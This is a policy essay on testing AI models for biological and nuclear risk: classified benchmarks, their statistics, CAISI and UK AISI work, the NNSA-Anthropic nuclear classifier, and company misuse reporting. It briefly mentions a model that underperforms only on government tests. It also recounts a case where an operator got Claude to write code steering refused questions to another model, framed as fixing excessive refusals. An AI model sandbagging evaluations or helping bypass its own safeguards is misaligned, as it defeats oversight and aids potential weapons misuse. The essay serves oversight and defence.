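A model's score means little unless it is compared with what an attacker could do without the model. An agency could repeat the 2025 laboratory trial's comparison of people who had models with people who had only the internet, this time using cleared participants. Complete beginners would be easy to find, because several million Americans hold clearances and most of them know no biology. But showing intelligence-based questions to dozens of people who are expected to fail strains the need-to-know rule. Cleared scientists who resemble the staff of a foreign programme are much scarcer, and many of them already work in biodefence, so they may know the answers.

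A cheaper method is to compare models by giving the same questions to the new model, its predecessor and the best model whose weights anyone can download. If the downloadable model does just as well, blocking the new one will not stop a competent attacker from getting the same help. This comparison measures what the release would add to the help already available from AI, but not how much any of the models improves a person's chances of success.

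The agency can also split the work between uncleared volunteers and cleared experts. The volunteers attempt a harmless proxy task with and without the model, and the experts, who know the real obstacle, judge how closely the task resembles it. This gives the agency actual evidence of uplift without showing the volunteers any secrets. The weak point is that outsiders cannot check the experts' judgement.

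### Scoring the answers and reporting the result

Graders should not know whether a person or a model wrote an answer, or which model it was. At least two graders should mark each answer independently, and the report should state how often they disagreed. Because few specialists have clearances, the same person may write a question, mark the answers and advise on policy. Someone who has spent years on a subject may also be too quick to accept a familiar solution and reject a new one.

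The classified answer key may be wrong. An intelligence report may describe how one programme tried to solve a problem, but there may be other, better ways, and a model that found one would lose marks. Graders should be free to accept answers that differ from the key. Government laboratories may occasionally be able to check a disputed point safely and lawfully, but such checks take time, so in most cases the result will depend on expert opinion.

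The full report will be classified, and the developer will usually need a version below the tear line. Both should state which version of the model the agency tested, with what safeguards and tools, how many questions it asked, how old the underlying information is, and what it compared the model with. Under NSM-25, the institute that became CAISI was to be the main channel for telling a developer if any agency found that its model could significantly harm public safety. A developer should settle who will notify it, and how quickly, before it hands anything over.

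### What 40 secret questions can show

Suppose an agency has enough good intelligence for 40 questions, and the model gets 30 right, or 75%. If the 40 are a random sample of the questions that matter, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 40) = 0.134,

or about 13 points either way. The model's true ability could plausibly be anywhere between 62% and 88%. If the developer and the agency had agreed that anything above 70% would call for stronger safeguards, they could not be confident that the model was over the line.

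The same score on DualChem's 600 questions would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points. An agency that wanted a margin of 5 points would need about 290 questions, more than most intelligence files could supply.

Comparing two models is harder still. If the next model gets 34 right, an improvement of 10 points, the margin of error on that difference is about 17 points when the two scores are treated as separate samples. Because both models answered the same questions, testers can compare them more precisely by looking only at the questions on which the models differed. In the best case, the new model got right everything that the old one did and four more. Yet if the two were equally good, all four differences would still favour the same model one time in eight, which is well short of the one-in-twenty standard that researchers conventionally use.

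The real margin of error is probably wider, because questions drawn from intelligence come in clusters. If the 40 questions cover eight cases, with five on each, a model that understands a case will tend to get all five right. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers within a case, the 40 questions provide about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the margin grows to 23 points. Asking each question several times averages out variation between the model's attempts but adds no new cases.

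A small test can still be useful. If a model gets 2 or 39 out of 40, the result is clear without statistical analysis. One correct answer to a problem that a real programme failed to solve may also deserve attention, whatever the average score. Testers should report such answers individually to people cleared to read them, and avoid reducing the set to a percentage that looks more exact than it is.

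### Old questions, weak elicitation and late results

A question written from a 2019 report may test an obstacle that a commercial supplier has since removed. A high score on it then means little, and the agency may be missing the new obstacle. Questions also stop distinguishing between models once every new model gets them right. In NSM-25, Biden asked for regular updates to the automated tests for nuclear risks from AI. But an agency that replaces every question each year can't tell whether models are improving, so it should keep some old ones.

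Weak elicitation is harder to notice. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through careful prompting, good tools and repeated attempts. A cleared virologist who has rarely used the model may type each question once and accept a mediocre answer. Novices in the computer-based study similarly did worse using models than the models did alone. Developers' engineers are better at elicitation, but most can't see the questions. They can prepare the tools and prompts on harmless problems, then give them to the cleared team.

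Before using any secret questions, the team can run an ordinary test in the secure room to check whether the setup there weakens the model's performance. If a model that scores about 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test outside scores only 40% on the classified network, the setup is suppressing a good part of the model's ability, and a low score on the secret questions would not be good evidence that the model is safe. The check will not detect a model that recognises a government test and underperforms only on that test.

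Finally, the result may come too late. If an agency gets a model 30 days before release and needs 10 days to install it, five to run the questions, 10 to score the answers and 10 for officials to decide what the developer may hear, the developer gets the result five days after release. The agency could save most of the lost time by rehearsing on an older model and getting the wording of possible findings approved in advance. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of UK AISI, said that "the relative speed of the technology" compared with governments keeps her up at night.

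A late test result is still useful if the developer can tighten its filters. If the model's weights have been published, the result is mostly useful for preparing defences and making decisions about the next model.

### What CAISI has announced and what it has done

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the documents here call it CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary testing agreements with it in August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 5, 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations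 by then, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

In the same announcement, NIST said that officials from across government may take part in evaluations and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The taskforce started in November 2024 with members from the Energy Department and its laboratories, Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA). It therefore puts CAISI in contact with people who have seen secret threat information.

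NIST also wrote that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* restated this as the stronger claim that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST did not say whether any of the 40 evaluations had used a classified network, or how many had covered biology. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the administration did not disclose the agreements' details.

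Unclassified biological testing is better documented. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both of which covered biology. Less has been published since. In June 2026 Senator Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

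The public record shows that CAISI tests unreleased models, gets versions with fewer safeguards, and has tested for biological risk. It doesn't show that CAISI has run a classified biological evaluation, though the agency may have done so without disclosing it. The closest confirmed precedent comes from the nuclear field. In November 2024, Anthropic disclosed that the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, had been testing Claude in a Top Secret environment since that April.

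CAISI's brief may also be too narrow. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI, with help from the taskforce, also test biological design tools, which are specialised models that propose proteins or DNA sequences. Many of these tools come from universities that have no agreement with CAISI.

### UK AISI and its links to the security services

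UK AISI is part of Britain's science ministry and has more money than CAISI. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its government backing at £360 million, compared with about $10 million for CAISI in 2026, though the two figures may not cover the same number of years. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that the government added £120 million in October.

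The institute has tested models' knowledge of chemistry and biology since its early days. In May 2024 it reported that several models had answered more than 600 private, expert-written questions about as well as people with doctoral training. It has also tried to break developers' safeguards. OpenAI said in September 2025 that UK AISI had been probing its protections against biological misuse since May, using versions and internal information unavailable to the public, and had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI fixed problems in its systems in response to some of them.

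When British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would work with the wider national security community, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does Britain's main research on chemical and biological defence at Porton Down. The institute could plausibly get secret threat information this way, but how much of it reaches the institute's biological tests is not public. Its 600 questions were private, which is a weaker restriction than being classified.

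In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It published findings six days after the model was announced, and News Times reports that security experts cited them widely. That speed shows that a government institute can keep up with a release, but the findings that drew attention concerned cyber attacks, which testers can simulate on computers, and testing for biological risks is slower.

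Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab might not do this work. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) presents the lab as a way to use AI against biological threats, starting with detecting outbreaks and speeding up vaccines and treatments.

### OpenAI and Los Alamos

In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and has a large biology division, announced a joint study of how AI affects laboratory work. They planned to have experienced scientists and novices carry out standard, harmless tasks with help from GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, which could look at images and hold a spoken conversation. Earlier tests had mostly used written questions, but a person at a lab bench who can show the model what went wrong might get more help from it.

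The announcement concerned proxy tasks and gave no indication that the study would use intelligence or classified questions. OpenAI and Los Alamos do not appear to have published the study's results. Any findings would describe a model that OpenAI has replaced several times. The 2025 laboratory trial has since publicly answered a similar question.

Los Alamos and OpenAI also have a separate arrangement that people may confuse with the biology study. CSIS reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer to speed up national security research. This shows that a weapons laboratory can host a commercial model, but not that anyone there has used the model to test for biological risk.

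Los Alamos would still be a reasonable place to test a model with classified material. Horizon names it, along with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, as a possible site for classified evaluations because all three have secure facilities and experts on weapons of mass destruction.

### The gap in US policy

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorize compulsory licensing. The order does not mention biology, an omission that the biodefence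 newsletter writer mattsbiodefense (2026) called conspicuous in *Five Things*.

Three days later Trump issued NSPM-11, on AI in national security, which rescinded Biden's NSM-25. For chemical and biological threats, NSM-25 had asked only for preparations, not a classified testing programme. It went further on cyber threats, giving the NSA 120 days to develop rapid classified testing. It also told the Energy Department to seek the same capability for nuclear threats, with the infrastructure to run classified tests and the legal and technical means to transfer models quickly.

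The Energy Department, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days to write a roadmap for future classified evaluations, covering their scope, scale and priority and how to protect secrets. Homeland Security was to supply threat information, judge whether proposed tests were feasible and help interpret the results. The Energy Department had 270 days to set up a pilot project that could provide experts and facilities for classified tests. In the meantime, the commerce secretary's unclassified testing was to cover biology.

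The roadmap was due on May 22, 2025, and the pilot on July 21, counting from October 24, 2024. Both deadlines fell under the next president. Officials do not appear to have published the roadmap or confirmed that the pilot began. They might have finished the roadmap and kept it secret, and the Energy Department may be able to continue a pilot under its other powers. The rescission removed the instruction, so an official who wants to continue the work now needs another reason to fund it.

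There are practical reasons to have started with cyber. Horizon attributes the current division of work to new models' effect on cybersecurity. Testers can also have a model attack a simulated network and see within hours whether it breaks in. A biological benchmark would have all the problems with graders, comparison groups and small samples. But officials could copy the access period and the protections for weights from the cyber order without first solving those problems, and the developers that volunteer for cyber testing would already know the procedure.

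The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the voluntary cyber process may leave gaps if major developers decline to join, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that the order relies on existing funds. The government has not published the testing framework, so outsiders can't tell how well it would transfer to biology.

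No biological counterpart has appeared publicly since. The research service updated a separate briefing for Congress, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), on November 16, 2026. It covers a July policy on high-risk research and a November 5 policy requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, but mentions no classified test of AI models for biological risk. The nearest new government-backed test, DualChem, is unclassified and covers chemistry. A secret biological benchmark could still exist, and a government would have some reason not to disclose it.

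Staffing may be part of the explanation. Three former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force will cover biosecurity, among other areas, and has 120 days to make recommendations. That deadline would fall around the beginning of February 2027.

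## Turning secret findings into safeguards a developer can use

Suppose an agency tests a new model with secret questions and finds that it can solve the laboratory problem that stopped a hostile group. Most of the engineers who could make the model refuse to help with that problem have no clearance. Until they get the finding in a form they are allowed to read, the model will keep giving users the same answers.

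An agency can release a finding in five main forms.

| Form | What the developer learns | What could leak | How the developer can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear-line report | A general conclusion in words | A source, if the wording is too specific | Ask about the age and number of sources, and compare with open research |
| Pass or fail against a threshold | Whether the model crossed a line | The subject of the test, if the developer submits many versions | Submit an older model, unlabelled, alongside the new one |
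| List of risk indicators | Which features of a conversation should cause concern | The agency's priorities | Try the list on ordinary conversations and see whom it flags |
| Invented training examples | A pattern to imitate | The secret itself, if an example is too close to a real case | Test the result on examples that somebody else wrote |
| Filter built with government help | Which conversations to block or review, though perhaps not why | Traces of the material used to train it | Measure how often it flags harmless conversations |

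### Tear lines and downgrading

The text below a tear line gives the substance of a report without identifying its sources or methods. With a paper report, an officer could tear off the lower part and hand it over. That part may still be classified, though at a lower level, so a developer whose engineers have no clearances should ask for an unclassified version.

It is hard to remove the secrets from a report and leave something useful. Suppose a Top Secret report cites an insider's account that a named group's trained biologists have failed four times at one laboratory step. An official removes the group, the step, the failures and the insider. The developer then reads only that some well-trained groups still lack practical skills. An engineer can't use that to adjust a filter, and MITRE published much the same conclusion in 2024.

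The official could instead write that questions about failed experiments deserve more scrutiny than requests for explanations, even when the user is plainly an expert. That doesn't identify the group either, and an engineer could act on it the same day. But the official needs to know what the developer's filters can distinguish, so the developer should explain that before anyone starts drafting.

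The US government has given the public vague warnings before. Its colour-coded terrorism alert, introduced in 2002, never fell below the middle of its five levels and gave people little idea of what to do differently. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced it with alerts that were supposed to describe a particular threat and expire on a set date. Both features would also be useful in a warning to a developer.

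Downgrading means lowering the classification of information so that more people can read the original. Hersman wants "time-driven downgrading" alongside tear lines, so that secrets reach a wider group on a schedule. US officials already set a date or event for declassification when they classify something, normally within 10 years, or 25 if it is especially sensitive. They can keep information classified for longer if it would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of a weapon of mass destruction, and much of what a developer would like to know falls into those categories.

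Ten years is also far too long for a company that releases a model every few months. An agency could set a much earlier declassification date for the test result than for the intelligence behind it. For example, it might keep the questions secret but release the model's score once the developer has installed a safeguard.

### Pass or fail

A pass-or-fail verdict is the easiest result to release because it reveals so little. If the model fails, the engineers know that they need stronger safeguards, but not against what. They may restrict all of biology to be safe. Or they may restrict one subject at a time and resubmit the model until it passes, which would tell them what the agency was worried about. In principle, ten verdicts can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so an agency would have to limit the number of attempts.

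A verdict also doesn't show how close the result was. With only 40 questions, a model that scores a few points above the threshold might have done so by chance. The developer should ask for a third possible verdict, "too close to tell".

### The nuclear classifier

The fullest public example of turning secret knowledge into a safeguard concerns nuclear weapons and grew out of tests of Claude that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency's staff tested Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looking for ways that people could misuse them, for instance to develop weapons.

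After a year of this, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let the company's team use it. Neither has published the list, and Anthropic does not say whether it is unclassified.

Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen. NNSA could not show them its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its customers' conversations. So to test the classifier, Anthropic took some example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes based on the agency's comments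 and repeated the process.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the invented prompts both to train the classifier and to test it, but Anthropic's own account mentions only testing. If any prompt was used for both, the test results would overstate how well the classifier works.

Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21, 2025. In preliminary tests, it had caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The tests used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

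From these figures, we can estimate that about 220 of the 300 prompts were harmful and 80 were harmless. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so 5.2% of the harmful prompts must equal 3.8% of the total, which means about 73% of the prompts were harmful.

A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3.7%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts with no errors. The invented harmless prompts were probably harder to classify than the average real conversation, since most real conversations have nothing to do with nuclear physics. Even so, zero false alarms in this test is weak evidence that there will be few in use.

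### The classifier in use

Anthropic first ran the classifier as an experiment on a share of Claude's conversations. It soon produced false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging conversations that merely discussed those events. A second Anthropic system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, used the extra context to classify these as harmless.

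The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running. This shows that it worked outside the original test, though it would probably have more trouble detecting people who were trying to sound innocent. Anthropic did not say how many conversations the classifier had flagged, how many of those flags were false, or whether it had caught a real attempt at misuse.

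As of October 2026, Anthropic's account still gave only the preliminary figures, and no better ones appear to have been published. The company had promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it co-founded, so that other developers could copy it. The forum's *Research Update* (2026), published that January, lists classifiers among possible safeguards for nuclear risks but does not mention any other company that has adopted one.

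The partnership may not have survived. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The outcome of that review does not appear to be public. Anthropic can keep running a classifier it has already built, but without NNSA it has nobody to confirm that the indicators are still right.

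Some critics doubt that the classifier was worth building. Gault (2025) asked in the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan* whether it would work. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise security theatre. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

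A model can't recite documents it has never seen, as she says, but it might work out something sensitive from public ones. In an exercise at Livermore in the 1960s, a few young physicists without access to nuclear secrets produced a credible weapon design from open literature. The Frontier Model Forum's update gives a better reason for doubt. It concludes that a lack of nuclear material is the main thing holding attackers back, and that a lack of knowledge matters much less. If so, even a perfect classifier would prevent little harm.

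### A thousand false alarms for each true one

A filter that is nearly always right can still produce mostly false alarms, because very few users are dangerous. Let b be the share of conversations that are dangerous, d the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. Then

false alarms per true alarm = f × (1 − b) ÷ (d × b).

Suppose one conversation in a million is dangerous, and the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The formula gives 1,053 false alarms for each true one. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, 10 would be dangerous, and the filter would flag 9 or 10 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones. If each alarm took five minutes to review, the developer would need more than 100 full-time reviewers.

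The table shows what different improvements would do.

| Filter | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1,053 |
| Catches every dangerous conversation | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 105 |
| Adds a second check that keeps 90% of true alarms and removes 99% of false ones | 8.6 | 100 | 12 |

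Catching the last 5% of dangerous conversations barely changes the ratio. The second check helps most, and one or two people could review the remaining alarms. However, it discards one true alarm a day, and it works this well only if it detects things that the first filter missed. Anthropic's summaries detected such things in the case of the news about the Middle East because they drew on several conversations at once.

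A developer can also look at accounts rather than single conversations, since someone working on a weapon would probably ask for help many times. If the developer reviews only accounts with at least three alarms in ten conversations, it will still find nearly every attacker whose conversations are all dangerous. An ordinary user whose conversations each have an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm has about a 1 in 8 million chance of being reviewed.

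Biologists are more likely than other users to set off false alarms. If 1% of the 10 million conversations are about biology and all the false alarms are among them, the filter flags 10% of harmless biology conversations. A virologist with a 10% chance of a false alarm in each conversation has a 7% chance of at least three in ten conversations, which would put them under review. The same rule protects nearly everyone else.

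The harm a false alarm does depends on how the developer responds to it. If the model only declines to answer, a student curious about an outbreak may move on, but a vaccine researcher who loses one answer in ten may switch to another model. Suspending her account or treating her as a suspect would be worse. A developer can therefore accept a fairly high rate of false alarms from a filter that only picks conversations for a second automatic check, but it needs much stronger evidence before it acts against a user.

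### Whether the method would work for biology

Weapons design is a small and fairly distinct part of nuclear science, so reactor engineers, doctors and students seldom need to ask about it. But someone developing a vaccine may study the same organism as an attacker, use many of the same methods, and ask the same questions when an experiment fails.

Marshall and colleagues describe the boundary of risk in biology as a gradient rather than a solid line. Their benchmark, *BioTIER*, divides the subject into three sets. The first is a very small set of the most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse to discuss with practically anybody. The second is research that could be misused, which a model should discuss only with verified scientists. The third includes harmless questions about alarming subjects, which a model should always answer. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542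 prompts and had to agree on each one.

A biological filter built this way has to take into account who is asking as well as what they ask. Developers already do some of this. Anthropic's plan for its stronger safeguards exempted some users from blocking, and combined classifiers that block dangerous exchanges immediately with more powerful ones that check for evasion afterwards. A government's list of indicators would have to fit into a system like that, rather than simply divide conversations into harmful and harmless as NNSA's did.

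*BioTIER* also shows that experts can write much of such a list without secret information. An agency could start from the open list and change only what its intelligence contradicts. If it knew that trained groups kept failing at something in the second set, it could ask developers to move that topic to the first, without saying why. Each prompt also has an estimate of the asker's skill (low, medium or high), so the agency could limit the change to questions that seem to come from experts.

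Someone in government would have to approve the changes. For the nuclear classifier, one agency supplied the indicators and confirmed the labels, with help from the national laboratories. But expertise on biological weapons is spread across the health, agriculture, homeland security, defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies. The agency that produced a piece of classified information normally has to agree to its release. If an indicator drew on information from five agencies, and each independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only 33% of the time. The agencies may also disagree about the labels, since an intelligence analyst may want to block a question that the health department wants vaccine developers to ask.

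What a biological list would reveal is also less clear than what a nuclear one would. Nuclear officials have detailed guides to what they may release, because US law treats weapons data as secret from the start. Most biological facts are public, so the only secret in a list might be that a government chose those items. That makes an unclassified list easier to write, but it also makes it harder to judge whether the items together reveal what the government knows.

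An unclassified list might still be hard to share within a company. Hersman notes that export-control and nonproliferation laws forbid passing on information that could help spread weapons, and that a developer can face civil or criminal penalties for sending controlled findings to the wrong person. She thinks this makes it safer for companies to stay silent. US export rules can treat showing controlled technical information to a foreign colleague in the same office as an export to that colleague's country. A developer should therefore ask the agency to state in writing who may read the list.

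Good training examples are hard to get in both fields because real dangerous conversations are rare and private. A classifier trained on invented examples may learn how the writers imagine an attacker talks. If all the harmful examples are blunt and all the harmless ones are polite, it will learn to detect bluntness. Marshall and colleagues varied the length, tone and directness of their prompts to avoid this. People who did not write the training examples should write the test. In biology, they should include working scientists, whose ordinary questions can sound alarming.

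Exchanging invented prompts and official labels would probably work for biology too. The false-alarm rate probably would not stay near zero as it did for nuclear topics, because harmless biology conversations resemble dangerous ones much more closely. Even so, if a lack of expertise holds back biological attackers more than nuclear ones, a moderately good biological filter could prevent more harm than an excellent nuclear one. An agency could test the approach cheaply by starting with one narrow topic on which it holds most of the information itself.

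Governments can also help improve filters by attacking them. Anthropic says that American and British government testers examined its classifiers before and after deployment, and that it strengthened them in response. Such testing requires no secret indicators, and the developer can verify each weakness itself. Testing improves how well a filter enforces the developer's chosen boundary, but checking whether that boundary is in the right place requires threat information.

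### Filters that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic generated most of the nuclear test prompts, NNSA confirmed the labels, and nobody else has seen the indicators. An outside researcher would therefore have to trust Anthropic and NNSA that the classifier catches the right conversations.

Outsiders can measure how often a model wrongly refuses harmless questions by sending it some and counting the refusals, as Marshall and colleagues do with a public tracker. *BioTIER* has 144 prompts that a model should always answer. If a model answered them all, a researcher could be fairly confident that its refusal rate on questions like those was below about 2%. But without knowing a secret indicator, the researcher can't count the dangerous requests it should have caught.

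If the agency trains the filter and delivers it finished, developers may be in much the same position as with a cleared colleague's unexplained rule. The engineers can't tell which exceptions are safe or when an indicator has gone out of date. Each indicator should therefore have an expiry date, like the newer terrorism alerts, so that the agency has to confirm it or let it lapse.

### What a filter can reveal

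A filter that works can reveal the secret it is based on. Anyone who asks a model the same questions every week will see which ones it stops answering. If the model starts refusing one new topic the day after its developer receives a warning, a hostile group stuck on that topic may conclude that someone has been reporting on its work. Comparing two companies' models could reveal the same thing if only one company had received the warning.

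Developers can hide a change based on secret intelligence among other changes. If a routine update restricts 50 topics and only one of them comes from intelligence, an observer can't easily pick it out. But scientists then lose the model's help with 49 topics for the sake of concealment. Waiting for the next scheduled update takes no additional help away from scientists, but it leaves the gap in the safeguards open in the meantime.

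Another option is to let the model answer and send the conversation to a reviewer without the user knowing. This protects the source and may show the developer who is asking, but the user still gets the answer. That may be acceptable if the question only suggests interest. If the answer could help a hostile group get past the step that stopped it, the developer should refuse, and the agency should accept that the group may guess why.

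## Reporting suspected biological misuse from companies to government

A reviewer at an AI company who reads a suspicious conversation may learn something no intelligence agency knows, such as what a foreign laboratory is working on and where it needs help. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that US law does not generally require AI companies to alert the authorities to requests about biological weapons. Each company sets its own criteria for reporting, and only Anthropic appears to have published detailed cases.

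### The five cases Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026) withholds the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. Anthropic says they are working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm.

The most detailed case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. They seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate, even though its filter had blocked every exchange about the application.

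The investigators linked the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a service with zero data retention, meaning nobody keeps a record of what users type. When Claude refused a question, the platform passed it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and "government authorities". The operator returned within days and had Claude write much of the code that steered sensitive questions away from Claude. It described the job to Claude as a fix for excessive refusals.

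In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher could use only two of Anthropic's weakest, which the company judges gave mainly clerical help. In the third, a reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus.

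The last two cases involved toxins and venoms. The filters barely interfered because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds that might become medicines. One of them told Claude to be vague about the identity of certain substances in progress reports for a national research programme. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases for evading its regional restrictions, which is much easier to prove than weapons work.

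The mosquito-borne virus case is the only biological case in which Anthropic explains what first caught its attention, and the only one in which it specifically says it told a government. For the report as a whole, it says it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". It does not name the authorities or describe any reply.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that two former officials reviewed the report before its release. Reviewing a report is different from reading the conversations behind it. One of the officials, Andrew Weber, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. His description goes well beyond what Anthropic claims. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company does not know whether the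 research on the mosquito-borne virus "was meant to be weaponised".

Anthropic had commercial reasons to look vigilant, because it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn (WDBO, 2026). Its conclusion that powerful biology models should go only to verified users also suits its business, since it already sells them that way. But if Anthropic were inventing stories to flatter itself, it would probably have left out the one in which its own model helped the operator get around its safeguards.

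Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because it searched only this activity, the count can't show whether such work is more common in those countries than in laboratories with legitimate accounts.

### What is known about OpenAI and Google

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published comparable cases. Most of what is public about OpenAI's practice comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation in July 2026. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises the Journal's finding that hundreds of users had asked about biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of them. According to Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary, one user asked how to make a poison and mentioned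 killing his parents. People also asked Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok similar questions, and it was unclear whether they were trying to make weapons or testing the chatbots.

OpenAI says it contacts the police when it identifies an "imminent and credible" risk of harm. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* relays an earlier Journal report that the company typically refers 15 to 30 cases a year. Some employees wanted to refer more, while company lawyers argued for users' privacy.

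An imminence test makes some sense for a man who talks about poisoning his parents, although OpenAI apparently did not think he met it. It is a poor test for a laboratory because a scientist drafting a grant application may be years from producing anything, and by the time the danger is imminent, the developer's information will be of little use.

### One account, from first alert to reply

In a hypothetical case, a user spends three weeks asking a model for help with experiments on a dangerous virus, and an automatic filter flags several of the conversations. No one has read them yet, and the flags are based only on what the user typed.

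A reviewer with training in biology then reads the flagged conversations. She can tell whether the science is dangerous and how much the model helped, but not whether the user is entitled to do the work, because a vaccine researcher might ask the same questions. A government agency could tell her whether a public body had approved the project, but it is too early to ask, since she may be able to clear the user without the agency's help.

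If the reviewer is still worried, the company's investigators look at payments, login addresses and linked accounts. Only a few people should have access to the file at this stage, because it now identifies someone. The investigators may find that ten accounts share a payment card, but they can't confirm that the name on it is real. They also can't see what the user asked other companies' models. If the user came through a service with zero data retention, there may be no conversations to read.

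The company's lawyers then decide what it may disclose. In the United States, a natural recipient is the FBI, which has long had a weapons of mass destruction coordinator in each field office. A useful referral would explain in one page what the user wanted, why the reviewer was worried, how much the model helped, and what the company has already done. It should also list any innocent explanations the company could not rule out.

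The agency can check the user's name against government records, intelligence reports and referrals from other companies. It may find that she works on a government-funded vaccine, or that an ally has been watching her institute for years. If it needs the full conversations, it can require the company to preserve them for 90 days, and then for another 90, while it seeks a warrant. Only the agency officials handling the case should see her name.

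Meanwhile, the company must either ban the user or monitor her. A ban stops the model from helping her but alerts her, and she may return, as the operator in Anthropic's case did within days. An agency may prefer to leave the account open, but the model could then keep helping her. The company should decide under its own rules before it hears from the agency, partly for legal reasons.

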